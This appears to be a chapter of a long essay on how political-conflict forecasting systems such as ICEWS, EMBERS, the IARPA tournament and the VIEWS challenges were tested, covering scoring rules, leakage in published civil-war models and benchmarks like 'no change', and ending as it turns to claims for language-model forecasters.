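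The regular Polity data and the public list of instability episodes on the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page* both end in 2018. Anyone extending the re-test beyond that year has to code the onsets independently and find another source for regime type. Armitage, for example, uses ratings from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy differently. Replacing the model's strongest variable with a new input in effect creates a new model, and neither the 86 percent of 1995 to 2004 nor the 35 percent of 2005 to 2014 measures its accuracy.

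## ICEWS, the Pentagon's crisis warning system, from 2007

The task force's model could identify countries in danger but not the month when trouble would start. Military commanders wanted warnings on a shorter timescale. In early 2007 DARPA, which had paid for crisis indicators in the 1970s, asked companies for a system that would read the news continuously and forecast crises. It was meant to cover events including riots, regime changes, economic collapses, insurgencies and wars between countries (Keller, 2007, *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars*).

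DARPA also wanted ICEWS to advise commanders. A commander would be able to change an input and see the effect on the forecast. In the second of three phases, the system would suggest strategies that combined diplomatic, informational, military and economic actions. The third phase would be a live test in a military theater.

Lockheed Martin won a 15-month contract worth $1.3 million for the first phase. In October 2007, the month the program started, Lockheed Martin (2007) announced that ICEWS would predict crises with more than 80 percent accuracy and provide strategies and tactics. The well-known 80 percent figure therefore began as a target and only later became a result. It applied only to the forecasts, because DARPA's accuracy targets did not cover the quality of the advice.

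### From news stories to forecasts

Sean O'Brien, who ran the program at DARPA, reported that the project collected 6.5 million news stories from 75 sources, along with data from about 100 other sources on economies, leaders and societies. These figures come from his 2008 slides for government agencies, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) Computational Social Science Experimental Proving Ground*.

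Philip Schrodt's group developed TABARI, the software that turned the stories into event data by looking up names and verbs in large dictionaries. Schrodt, who worked on Lockheed Martin's team, reports in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict* (2013) that the program read only the first four sentences of each story and still produced three million events.

Coding the text took six minutes, but preparing it was much harder. *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data* (Schrodt, 2010) describes a news archive that gave very different results for the same search run minutes apart. Stories about commemorations of the Second World War could look like new fighting between the United States, Germany and Japan. Sports reports also caused trouble, because a program that matches words can mistake a World Cup "battle" between the Netherlands and Spain for a war.

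Many stories were duplicates, and the team deleted those whose first 48 characters matched. Schrodt did not think the remaining duplicates did much harm to forecasts, since editors repeat the news they consider important. But they can distort comparisons over time. If local newspapers put more stories online each year, a country may appear to become more violent when only the reporting has increased.

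Several research groups then built forecasting models. Michael Ward's group, first at the University of Washington and later at Duke, used statistical models that took account of trade, travel and events in nearby countries. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) describes the group's later model of rebellion, which counts hostile statements, such as threats and demands, between a government and its opponents. These statements hardly raise the risk of rebellion where the government excludes no ethnic group from power, and they raise it most where it excludes one or two. The model also includes income, elections and rebellions in neighboring countries.

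Other groups built agent-based models, which simulate many people or factions responding to one another by fixed rules. These models took so much work that one covered only six of the most difficult countries and another only four.

Lockheed Martin's team combined the forecasts with a Bayesian network, which learns from past cases how reliable each model is. Suppose a rebellion was under way in 60 percent of the training cases where model A predicted one and model B did not. The network would then forecast a 60 percent chance of rebellion the next time the models disagreed in that way. A later version took a weighted average of the models' forecasts. If three models with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put the risk at 80, 40 and 10 percent, the combined forecast is 40 + 12 + 2 = 54 percent.

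Combining the models made sense because they failed in different countries. In the test years, at least one model predicted the rebellion in every affected country except Bangladesh.

### The first-phase contest

Several teams, under different lead contractors, competed in the first phase. They forecast events in 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area, which ranged from India and China to Fiji and contained about half the world's population. DARPA gave the teams data on crises from 1998 to 2004 and withheld the 2005 and 2006 data to test their forecasts.

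For each country and quarter, the teams had to give the probability of five types of crisis six months ahead. They also forecast the overall intensity of conflict, on a scale from 0 (no crisis) to 4 (war). DARPA had set three targets in advance: accuracy above 80 percent, a hit rate of 80 percent and a precision of 70 percent, which allows up to 30 percent of warnings to be false alarms. (Schrodt's 2013 slides put the precision target at 75 percent.)

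Only Lockheed Martin's team passed. It met the targets for overall intensity and for three types of crisis:

| Type of crisis | Definition | Met the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | Organized opposition seeking autonomy or independence | Yes |
| Insurgency | Organized opposition seeking to overthrow the government | Yes |
| Ethnic or religious violence | Violence between groups that is not directed at the government | Yes |
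| Domestic political crisis | Significant opposition short of rebellion or insurgency, such as disruptive strikes | No |
| International crisis | Conflict or increased tension between countries | No |

Later accounts were less exact. Schrodt wrote in 2010 that Lockheed Martin's models had passed the benchmarks "on five indicators of political activity", but DARPA's slides show that the models missed the benchmarks for two of the five types of crisis. When the results were scored quarter by quarter, the forecasts of ethnic and religious violence also narrowly missed the benchmarks.

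Two of the contest's rules made it easier to pass. Under one, DARPA scored each team on its best three of the five types of crisis. If a team had an even chance of passing on each type, and the results were independent, it would pass on at least three types half the time. If it had to name its three types beforehand, it would pass on all three only one time in eight.

The other rule covered uncertain forecasts. A probability of two-thirds or more counted as a prediction that the crisis would occur, one-third or less as a prediction that it would not, and anything in between as no forecast. In O'Brien's worked example for Bangladesh, half of the eight forecasts of international crisis fell in this middle range. Forecasters can reasonably abstain, but they are likely to do so on the hardest cases. If scorers leave those cases out, the accuracy figure covers mainly the easy ones, so a buyer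 needs to know how many were excluded.

### What the withheld years could prove

This was still a better test than most earlier ones. DARPA set the targets and withheld the answers, so teams could not adjust their models to fit them. Lockheed Martin's result shows that the patterns its models found in 1998 to 2004 held for the next two years, at least for three types of crisis.

But the contest began in late 2007, so the modelers already knew what had happened in 2005 and 2006, including the military coup in Thailand and the uprising against Nepal's king, both in 2006. That knowledge could have influenced their choice of variables.

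A more serious limitation is that the contest scored whether a conflict was *present* in a given quarter, whereas the task force had tried to forecast onsets. Scoring presence made a forecast of "no change" a very strong benchmark.

Suppose that five of the 29 countries have a rebellion throughout the two test years. In a sixth, a rebellion ends after the first year, and in a seventh, one begins at the start of the second. Rebellion is then present in 48 of the 232 country-quarters. A rule that predicts whatever was happening six months earlier gets 46 of the 48 right and raises two false alarms. Its accuracy of 98 percent, and its hit rate and precision of 96 percent each, easily pass all three of DARPA's targets, but it doesn't signal the only new rebellion until six months after it starts.

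This also explains how DARPA could ask for 70 percent precision when the task force's model reached about 7 percent. Predicting that a war will continue is much easier than predicting that one will start. O'Brien's slides compare the models with the preset targets and with one another, but not with a forecast of "no change", so they do not show how much the models improved on that forecast.

Accuracy was also the easiest of the three targets to meet. Schrodt reports a later attempt to forecast the same types of crisis with GDELT, a free collection of event data. Accuracy was above 90 percent in all four tests, but in three the hit rate was 64 to 67 percent, well below DARPA's target.

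O'Brien published an account of ICEWS in an academic journal in 2010 and compared it with earlier systems, including Bueno de Mesquita's. He wrote that ICEWS's collection of news was about a hundred times larger than any other he knew of. Accuracy is much harder to compare than the amount of data, because the 90 percent for Bueno de Mesquita's model and the task force's 80 percent measured different things. A system with a higher percentage may only have had an easier task.

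In the same slides that reported Lockheed Martin's success, O'Brien proposed a new program, arguing that the Defense Department had "no reliable, validated means" of answering major questions about human behavior. O'Brien also warned that joining untested models together would only produce wrong answers faster.

### Later tests by Ward's group

By 2012, Ward and colleagues had a separate model for each of the five types of crisis. On data they had not used to fit the models, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. However, much of such a score can come from ranking the Philippines, with its long-running insurgency, above New Zealand. A high score therefore does not show that a model can distinguish a quiet month in the Philippines from a dangerous one.

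The group knew that it had been improving its models against the same test data, so it also tried the insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using data that arrived after the modeling was finished. These were its highest estimates among 25 countries:

| Country | Estimated probability of insurgency | Insurgency recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 99.6% | Yes |
| India | 48.7% | Yes |
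| Bangladesh | 48.1% | No |
| Laos | 47.3% | No |
| Indonesia | 34.7% | No |
| Nepal | 19.8% | No |

The model ranked the two countries with insurgencies first and second. This is a good result, but both insurgencies were decades old, so predicting no change would also have identified both countries.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. With a warning level of 50 percent, the model correctly flags the Philippines but misses India, a hit rate of one out of two. Under DARPA's rule for uncertain forecasts, India, Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia would all count as "no forecast". The model would then be right about all 21 remaining countries, with a perfect hit rate and no false alarms.

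Ward and colleagues were generous to the model in a different way, calling Nepal the only real false alarm. They reasoned that Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia had seen some insurgent activity, though too little for the project to record an insurgency. That may be a sensible reading of those countries, but it relaxes the definition of an insurgency after the outcome is known.

They also combined the five models to estimate the chance of any crisis at all:

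Chance of any crisis = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If each of the five types of crisis has a 25 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. This assumes that the five risks are independent, but the same weak government may face several of them at once, so the true chance of at least one is lower. The group found that the combined forecast predicted too many crises but missed very few.

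### The Arab uprisings

After protesters overthrew Egypt's president in February 2011, *Wired* criticized the Pentagon's forecasting systems, including ICEWS, for failing to predict it. Ward's group replied on its blog, Predictive Heuristics. The post, *Prediction versus Explanation*, points out that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time.

The reply is correct, and Egypt doesn't count as a miss, because the system made no forecast about it. But the system's record in Asia isn't evidence that it would have foreseen Egypt. The events there probably fit best under domestic political crisis, one of the two categories on which Lockheed Martin's models had missed DARPA's targets.

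Better evidence came when Ward's group extended its work to the whole world. In February 2012 the Navy awarded Lockheed Martin $8.4 million to expand ICEWS over three years, according to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2012). The group then tested a worldwide model of civil war on months of data it had held back. With a warning level of 50 percent, the model identified 199 of 286 conflict cases, or 70 percent, and raised 33 false alarms, so 86 percent of its warnings were correct.

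The blog calls these 286 cases "onsets", but most must have been months in which a war was already under way, because it also reports that only four civil wars began in the test period. The model gave none of the four new wars a high probability. It put the risk at about 25 percent for Senegal the month before fighting began there, and at no more than 10 percent for Libya, Syria and Nigeria.

These low figures may still be useful. Four onsets in nearly 1,800 peaceful country-months is a base rate of about 0.2 percent, so 25 percent for Senegal was more than a hundred times that rate. An analyst who watched for unusual increases might have noticed it. But an official who acted only on probabilities above 50 percent would have had no warning of any of the four wars, even though the model had 86 percent precision.

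Predictive Heuristics acknowledges that the group's predictions "leave a lot to be desired". The blog also says that so little had appeared in print about ICEWS because the project was meant for operational use and articles about prediction had trouble getting through academic review. Lockheed Martin's list, *ICEWS Publications*, supports this account, since only two of its 21 items are academic journal articles and most of the rest are conference papers. Outside researchers therefore had much less to examine than King and Zeng had when they audited the task force.

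### The JASON report on rare events

In October 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, examined whether models could anticipate attacks on the scale of September 11, including those with weapons of mass destruction. Its report, *Rare Events*, concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

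The report's conclusion about catastrophic terrorism does not apply directly to ICEWS, because insurgencies in Asia are common enough to test forecasts against. It applies more closely to the crises a government fears most, such as a war between nuclear powers. A good score on rebellions is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast those crises.

JASON allowed that modelers could get around the lack of cases by studying common events and extrapolating, if rare events are extreme versions of common ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rare Events* (2009), a summary of the report, says that JASON used this method to estimate a chance of about 7 percent that another attack on the scale of September 11 would occur somewhere in the world within ten years. The estimate depends on the assumption that large attacks follow the same pattern as small ones, which the method can't test.

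Some people had urged the Pentagon to suspend the usual scientific standards so that models could be used quickly. JASON called this misguided, however urgent the threat. It recommended that the Pentagon define baselines and measures of success, share its data and pay more attention to false alarms. ICEWS already had preset measures of success, which put it ahead of much of the work JASON reviewed, but it still needed a baseline such as a forecast of "no change".

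### Did the software read the news correctly?

Lockheed Martin's page on ICEWS uses the figure of 80 percent for the accuracy of both the system's forecasts and its event data. For the event data, this means that when the software records that police arrested a protester, the record is right more than 80 percent of the time. A system could record every event in the news correctly and still fail to predict next month's events.

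Ward and colleagues report that a newer coding program, JABARI, raised the share of correct records from 50 percent to more than 70 percent. Human graders within the project arrived at those figures through informal checks. Ward and colleagues put the best human coders at around 80 percent. The Penn State Event Data Project (2010), which Schrodt ran, estimated that people get about a quarter of cases wrong on long projects, even if they start out more than 90 percent accurate.

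All these figures cover only the records the software produced, so they leave out events it missed and events no newspaper reported. The Penn State project also found that news reports overrepresent violent events.

In an independent check published in *Science* in 2016, Wei Wang and colleagues compared protest records in ICEWS, GDELT and other collections, and found that they often disagreed about when and where protests had taken place. Only about a fifth of the GDELT protest records they sampled described a real protest. Two governments, one using ICEWS and the other GDELT, could therefore get quite different pictures of the same country. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass 2024) presents a newer collection, built from written histories of international crises, and reports that it captures more events, with fewer errors, than existing collections. But such histories take time to write, so they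 are of little use for warning.

Coding errors do not always ruin a forecast. If the software wrongly records 20 percent of events every month, a sudden rise in the count can still indicate a real change. Errors that affect both the warning signs and the list of outcomes are more dangerous. According to Schrodt, another news-coding program was one of the sources for the list of crises that the ICEWS models were meant to predict. If both programs misread the same stories, a false warning could be followed by a recorded crisis that never happened, and the forecast would count as correct.

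The test on early 2011 may have included a mistake of this kind. The data showed an insurgent event in Cambodia, where the model had estimated the risk at almost zero. Ward and colleagues suspected that the software had misread reports of fighting between Cambodian and Thai troops near a disputed temple. Such an error would have made the forecast look worse than it was, but a similar one could as easily have made it look better.

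### Use by the military, and the end of the public data

The Pacific and Southern Commands tested ICEWS in 2010 and 2011. Parts of it then moved into a planning network at US Strategic Command, beginning with iTRACE, the component that displays trends in the news. Analysts can check iTRACE against the original stories, so it is useful even to those who do not trust the forecasts.

*Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from about 2015 in the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that ICEWS became a permanent program that year. By then it could process a news story within 15 minutes and alert analysts to events they were following. There was also a classified version, so outsiders cannot check all the forecasts the military received.

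Mark Hoffman, a Lockheed Martin manager, told AFCEA's magazine that the program had met DARPA's targets. As an example of its success, he said that analysts using ICEWS had forecast a possible domestic political crisis in Paraguay three months before the country's parliament removed the president in June 2012. The warning would be impressive if few of the 177 countries ICEWS covered had received one that spring, but the article does not say how many did. Bill Nolte, a former intelligence official, told the magazine that such tools could reduce uncertainty but could not replace analysts.

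ICEWS cost about as much as the National Science Foundation spent over the same period on all research in international relations and comparative politics, according to an estimate in a post published by the NYU Center for Data Science. Schrodt gives a figure of $40 million for 2007 to 2011. For years only the Defense Department and a few academics could use the event data, according to Masad's *Getting Started with ICEWS in Python*. A public version appeared on March 27, 2015. It let outsiders study how the software had coded the news, but it did not include an archive of forecasts.

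The public feed ended in April 2023. The Political Instability Task Force funded its replacement, POLECAT, which uses machine-learning models instead of large dictionaries to identify events in the news. It classifies them with PLOVER, a newer coding scheme that Schrodt helped to develop. POLECAT's records go back to 2018, so the two collections overlap by about five years. Researchers can run the same forecasting method on both to measure how much the difference in coding affects the forecasts.

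## Leakage audits and forecasts scored in real time, 2011 to 2026

Outsiders could not score ICEWS forecasts afterward because there was no public archive of them. In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began funding projects in which forecasters had to submit each forecast before the event and someone else scored it. Academic groups later ran similar contests. The best evidence that these precautions were worthwhile came a decade later, from an audit of published models of civil war.

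### Leaks in published models of civil war

By the late 2010s, several papers in political science had reported that machine learning predicted civil war far better than logistic regression. A typical method was the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Kapoor and Narayanan checked these papers as part of their work on leakage. They found 15 papers from 2016 to 2021 that predicted civil war and tested the predictions on separate data. They could rerun the analysis for the 12 that shared complete code and data.

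Four of the twelve papers contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

The first was a 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues. More than 95 percent of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values. They filled the gaps with a program that used each test case's outcome, war or peace, to estimate the missing values. Suppose a country's agricultural exports are missing for a peaceful year. The program fills in a number typical of peaceful years, and the random forest, which has learned that such numbers go with peace, correctly predicts peace. Logistic regression usually gains less from this leak because it gives each variable a single weight, so it cannot learn that peace goes with a narrow band of values.

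Two sets of critics had already examined the paper, and Muchlinski and colleagues had published revised code in reply, but nobody had noticed the leak. One of the critics, Yu Wang, used the same filled-in data for a comparison published in 2019. Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood had done so in 2017. The table gives the AUROC of the best model of each kind in the three papers:

| Paper | Complex model, published | Regression, published | Complex model, corrected | Regression, corrected |
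|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Wang's complex model kept a lead of 0.01 over regression, but his test mixed earlier and later years. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, regression scored 0.80 and the complex model scored 0.77.

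The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, had a cruder leak. Its inputs included other scholars' records of when civil wars began and how many were in progress, which gave the model the outcome it was supposed to predict. Removing those inputs lowered its accuracy from the published 99.0 percent to 97.4 percent. Kaufman and colleagues compared their model with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1 percent of the time. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the corrected model.

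These corrections do not rule out that machine learning can help to forecast wars, because a test in which 95 percent of the values are guesses is a poor test of any method. Small samples are also a problem. In one of the papers without leakage, the test data contained only 11 onsets of civil war. The model's AUROC was 0.85, but the margin of error ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant difference between it and the competing models.

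Kapoor and Narayanan also concluded that nobody could have caught the four leaks by reading the papers. In the journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks whenever they report a model's accuracy. This would help if the answers are correct and someone can check them against the code. Forecasting events that have not happened yet is a simpler protection, because no program can fill gaps with an outcome that does not exist.

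### EMBERS and the protests of Latin America

A team led from Virginia Tech built EMBERS with IARPA funding. From November 2012 the system read news, blogs, tweets, exchange rates and food prices, and sent out about 40 alerts a day, mostly about coming protests, in ten Latin American countries. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the scoring. The system emailed each alert to IARPA, and the email fixed the alert's date. Analysts at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, listed the protests that newspapers reported, without the involvement of the EMBERS team, and MITRE scored the alerts against that list.

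Each alert named the date and city of a protest, the kind of people who would take part and their reason. Each of these four items was worth up to one point, for a maximum quality score of 4. For example, an alert might be two days off, name the right state but the wrong city, and get the group and the reason right but wrongly predict violence. It would score 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the place, 1 for the group and 0.67 for the type of event, for a total of 3.05.

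IARPA had set targets for each year. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report them beside the results:

| Measure (target / result) | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time in days | 1 / 3.9 | 3 / 7.5 | 7 / 9.8 |
| Quality score | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Hit rate | 50% / 80% | 65% / 65% | 80% / 79% |
| Precision | 50% / 59% | 65% / 94% | 80% / 87% |
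| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

EMBERS met all its targets except the one for quality, which it missed every year, and the last one for hit rate, which it missed by one point. Its live record is among the best of any political forecasting system, and its builders did not produce the figures.

The meaning of the figures depends on the matching rules. Under the basic rules, an alert could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, and a program chose the pairs that gave the highest total quality. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so many alerts would have matched one by chance. Lead time was counted from the alert to the newspaper report, not to the protest itself.

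The probability score is 1 minus the squared error of each alert's probability, averaged over all alerts. If EMBERS had given every alert the same probability, equal to its precision at the time, it would have scored about 0.76, 0.94 and 0.89 in the three years, slightly better than it did in each. Nobody could have known the precision exactly in advance, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks.

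Ramakrishnan and colleagues made a more informative comparison between EMBERS and a simple rule that issued alerts at the previous three months' rate of protests. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality under loose matching rules, and about 1.0 higher when a match also had to be within 300 kilometers. So its main advantage was in predicting where people would protest. Its lead was almost half a point in months of great upheaval, such as June 2013 in Brazil, and close to zero in ordinary months.

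Much of this success came from reading announcements. During the Brazilian protests of June 2013, about 68 percent of the alerts came from a component that looks for calls to protest on a stated date. The system missed the start of those protests, which began over a rise in bus fares, but then tracked their growth well. Such tracking would be useful to an official, but it is easier than foreseeing which fare rise will bring millions of people into the streets.

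Running EMBERS live also exposed faults that a hindcast could easily have hidden. In early 2015 the team replaced the software that recognizes dates in text. The new program did not support Portuguese, so the team adapted its Spanish rules. These worked badly, and EMBERS did not predict the size of the huge demonstrations in Brazil that March. In Mexico, protesters had advertised December 1, 2014, with the hashtag #1Dmx, which the system could not recognize as a date. It forecast a nationwide protest that day but did not predict its scale or most of its locations.

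Muthiah and colleagues also point out that protesters may call off a demonstration if the government answers their grievance in time, which would turn a correct alert into a false alarm. The same would happen if the government used the alert to arrest the organizers.

### The tournament for human forecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA also ran a contest in which five university teams gathered probabilities from volunteers on a common set of questions about world politics. IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score and used the unweighted average of a separate group of forecasters as the benchmark. Tetlock, whose team competed, had earlier said that Bueno de Mesquita's model needed to beat the same kind of benchmark, an average of several opinions.

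After two years, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, had improved on the benchmark by about 70 percent, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit four methods in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The project trained its volunteers to avoid common errors of judgment, had them work in teams and prediction markets, put the most accurate people together in teams of "superforecasters", and refined the formulas that combined forecasts.

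Part of the lead came from the other four teams' trouble finding and keeping enough volunteers. The result is still strong evidence, because the forecasters did not know the outcomes, IARPA chose the questions, and the project collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions. Those questions covered many more events than anyone could use to test a model of coups or civil wars.

IARPA could get so many results because it asked questions with clear answers that would arrive soon. One of the first, from September 9, 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Fifteen days later Vladimir Putin announced that he would run, which made the answer fairly obvious. A government would be more interested in how Putin's return would change Russian policy, but two honest judges could disagree about the answer. The tournament also couldn't easily test advice. If a minister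 asks what will happen under each of two policies, the government will adopt at most one, and nobody can score the forecast for the other.

Researchers have since adopted the same format, with short questions and fixed closing dates, to test language models.

### Coups and other irregular changes of leader

Ward's group, which had built models for ICEWS, moved to live forecasting in 2014. It tried to predict when a country's leader would lose power irregularly, through a coup, a rebellion or mass protest. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) combines several models, each built around a different theme. Each model separates countries that face some risk from those that face practically none, then estimates how soon a change is likely in the at-risk countries.

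They had only 45 such changes to learn from, across up to 168 countries over 13 years. That is about three and a half a year, or roughly a 1 percent chance for the average country in any six months.

On May 22, 2014, the Thai army seized power. The group had put the risk of an irregular change there at about 9 percent over six months. In a comment on Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a reader asked whether this meant a 91 percent chance that nothing of the kind would happen. Andreas Beger, one of the forecasters, correctly replied that it did, and that the probabilities have to be low because the events are so rare. Like the group's probability for civil war in Senegal, this one was low but far above average, about nine times as high.

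The group's forecast for the first half of 2015, which used data through December 2014, went less well than the previous year's. In January, Houthi rebels, who had held Yemen's capital since September, seized the presidential palace and the president resigned, though he withdrew his resignation a month later. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) reviews this case and lists the countries the model had ranked most at risk. Yemen was not in the top five. Burkina Faso came first with 5.8 percent, followed by Egypt with 5.5, Ukraine with 4.4 and India with 3.8.

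One round like this can hardly prove a model right or wrong. Even if the four highest probabilities were exactly correct, there was an 82 percent chance that none of those four countries would have an irregular change. Soldiers in Burkina Faso briefly deposed the interim president in September, after the forecast period had ended. The group had also changed the model that year by adding data from the 1990s, so the 2014 and 2015 results come from different versions.

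Ward and Beger (2017) report in *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* that the group issued new six-month forecasts every month in 2015. They call the forecasts "near" real-time because each was issued between five days and two weeks after its period began. Because the periods overlap, a single coup falls within six of them, so six apparent successes may all come from one event.

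### The VIEWS challenges

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. They have also organized two contests. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) introduces the first, which drew 15 teams. The teams used data through August 2020 to forecast how the number of deaths in Africa would change each month from October 2020 to March 2021. They also submitted hindcasts for 2017 to 2019, and an outside committee judged the entries.

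The organizers asked for forecasts of change because earlier systems had succeeded mainly at an easier task, forecasting whether an existing conflict would continue. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) write that a decade of research had greatly improved those forecasts. Forecasting a change proved much harder. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that, on common measures of accuracy, most of the models scored worse than a rule that always predicts "no change".

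The choice of measure mattered a great deal. In an invented set of ten countries, deaths rise by 50 in one and do not change in the others. A model forecasts a rise of 10 in the right country and 5 in each of the rest:

| | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 50 | 2,500 |
| Model | 85 | 1,825 |

The model gives the right country the highest forecast and wins on squared error, but it loses on absolute error because of its small mistakes about nine quiet countries. Similarly, in the contest, "no change" beat every country-level model on a measure based on absolute error with a penalty for getting the direction wrong.

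Some entries have both hindcast and live results. In the part of the contest that covered small grid squares instead of whole countries, the same model had the lowest squared error on both. This suggests that a careful hindcast can identify a good model. But the live test covered only six months, and in one of them the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed more than 1,300 people. A model's score could depend heavily on how well it forecast that war.

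For the second contest, the organizers asked for the probability of each possible death toll. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that deaths will be x or fewer, and H(x) is 0 if x is below the actual number and 1 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual number.

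Suppose that each of ten countries has a 10 percent chance of a conflict that kills 100 people, and one of them has it. Under the CRPS, where lower scores are better, a forecaster who predicts zero deaths for every country scores a total of 100. One who predicts 10 deaths for each, the correct average, scores 180. One who gives each country a 90 percent chance of zero deaths and a 10 percent chance of 100 scores 1 for each of the nine peaceful countries and 81 for the one with the conflict, a total of 90. The CRPS therefore rewards an honest warning about a small risk of disaster, which is often what a government needs.

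PRIO counted 13 teams and 23 models. The teams had to submit their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 by June 23, 2024. Hegre and colleagues described the models and scoring rules in print beforehand, so nobody could change the rules after seeing the results. The scoring committee included Schrodt and officials from the German foreign ministry and the UN's humanitarian office. This careful process was slow, and a team that entered in June 2024 had to wait a year for a full set of results.

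The benchmarks were harder to beat than those in most earlier studies. One, which the organizers call "conflictology", takes a country's death tolls in the past 12 months as the 12 equally likely outcomes for each coming month. For grid squares, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) uses a version that adds the eight neighboring squares, which gives 108 possible outcomes. The organizers added conflictology after the contest had started, so they included it for information and did not require entries to beat it. One team had already entered a model based on the same idea. Such a model cannot predict a new war, but a more complicated model should at least outperform it.

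Comparing these live scores with the same models' hindcasts for 2018 to 2023 requires care because the CRPS rises when wars are larger. A model can score worse in a violent year without having become less skilled, so the fair comparison is how far it beats the benchmark in each period. The decline of the task force's 2010 model after 2004 was easier to see because a hit rate does not depend on the size of the wars. The data also differ, since the organizers planned to score the live forecasts against provisional death counts and the hindcasts against final ones.

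In *VIEWS-PIN*, its 2026 report to a funder, PRIO says the contest closed with an event for participants in 2025 and that a public leaderboard shows each model's monthly results. Other researchers can also benchmark new models against VIEWS's archived forecasts, but some of these comparisons favor the new model. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a model called ShapeFinder, which finds past sequences of deaths similar to the latest one and averages what came next. The paper compares it with forecasts that VIEWS made live in 2022 and 2023. ShapeFinder used only data from before each six-month period, but its designers ran the comparison after the outcomes were known. They also chose the six-month horizon, whereas VIEWS had tuned its system for forecasts up to 36 months ahead. ShapeFinder's entry in the 2023–2024 contest is a fairer test.

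*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) makes a similar comparison for August 2024 to July 2025. A few wars can determine the result of such a test. In the paper's data, Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as the next country, while about 60 percent of countries had none.

### What governments did with these methods

Analysts in several branches of the US government used EMBERS while it was running. Some set it to send as many alerts as possible and sorted through them by their usual methods. Others wanted only the most reliable alerts, for example to study whether trouble in the oil market led to unrest in Venezuela. Because the first group accepted more false alarms to get a higher hit rate, no single published figure can describe both groups' experience.

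Starting in 2014, Ward and Beger produced live forecasts for the Political Instability Task Force, which could check them as events unfolded.

The tournament's methods had a more mixed reception. IARPA followed the tournament in 2017 with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which three research groups combined human forecasters with machines. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes how the earlier project had identified its best forecasters and given their judgments more weight. An internal prediction market where US intelligence analysts could trade on similar questions closed in 2020. The same year, the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for its own officials. Feder had complained in 2002 that the CIA saw an analyst as someone who writes reports, and winning a tournament did not by itself change that view.

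PRIO reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts for internal planning, and that Canada's defense department has started its own forecasting contest with help from VIEWS. But governments rarely tell PRIO how they use the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive. PRIO still gave itself the top mark for strengthening its partners' early warning, on the grounds that VIEWS is free and the leading public system. People downloaded VIEWS data from a UN data site more than 5,500 times in 2025, which shows interest but not that any forecast changed a decision.

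A fund that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working on with VIEWS may provide better evidence. It would release money for food crises automatically when a conflict index passes a set level. The organization would have to choose that level in advance, and each payment would leave a dated record of a forecast that someone acted on.

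## Claims for language-model forecasters and advisers, 2024 to 2026

The VIEWS contests scored statistical models and IARPA's tournament scored people, but many new claims of forecasting accuracy since 2024 have concerned large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models work with ordinary text, so an official can ask them about events for which no dataset exists, and can also ask them what the government should do. Builders still offer a past record as their main evidence, and one of the most widely publicized records came into question within days.

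### The superhuman claim of September 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called the bot superhuman and suggested that such systems could give policymakers "trustworthy, impartial probability assessments".

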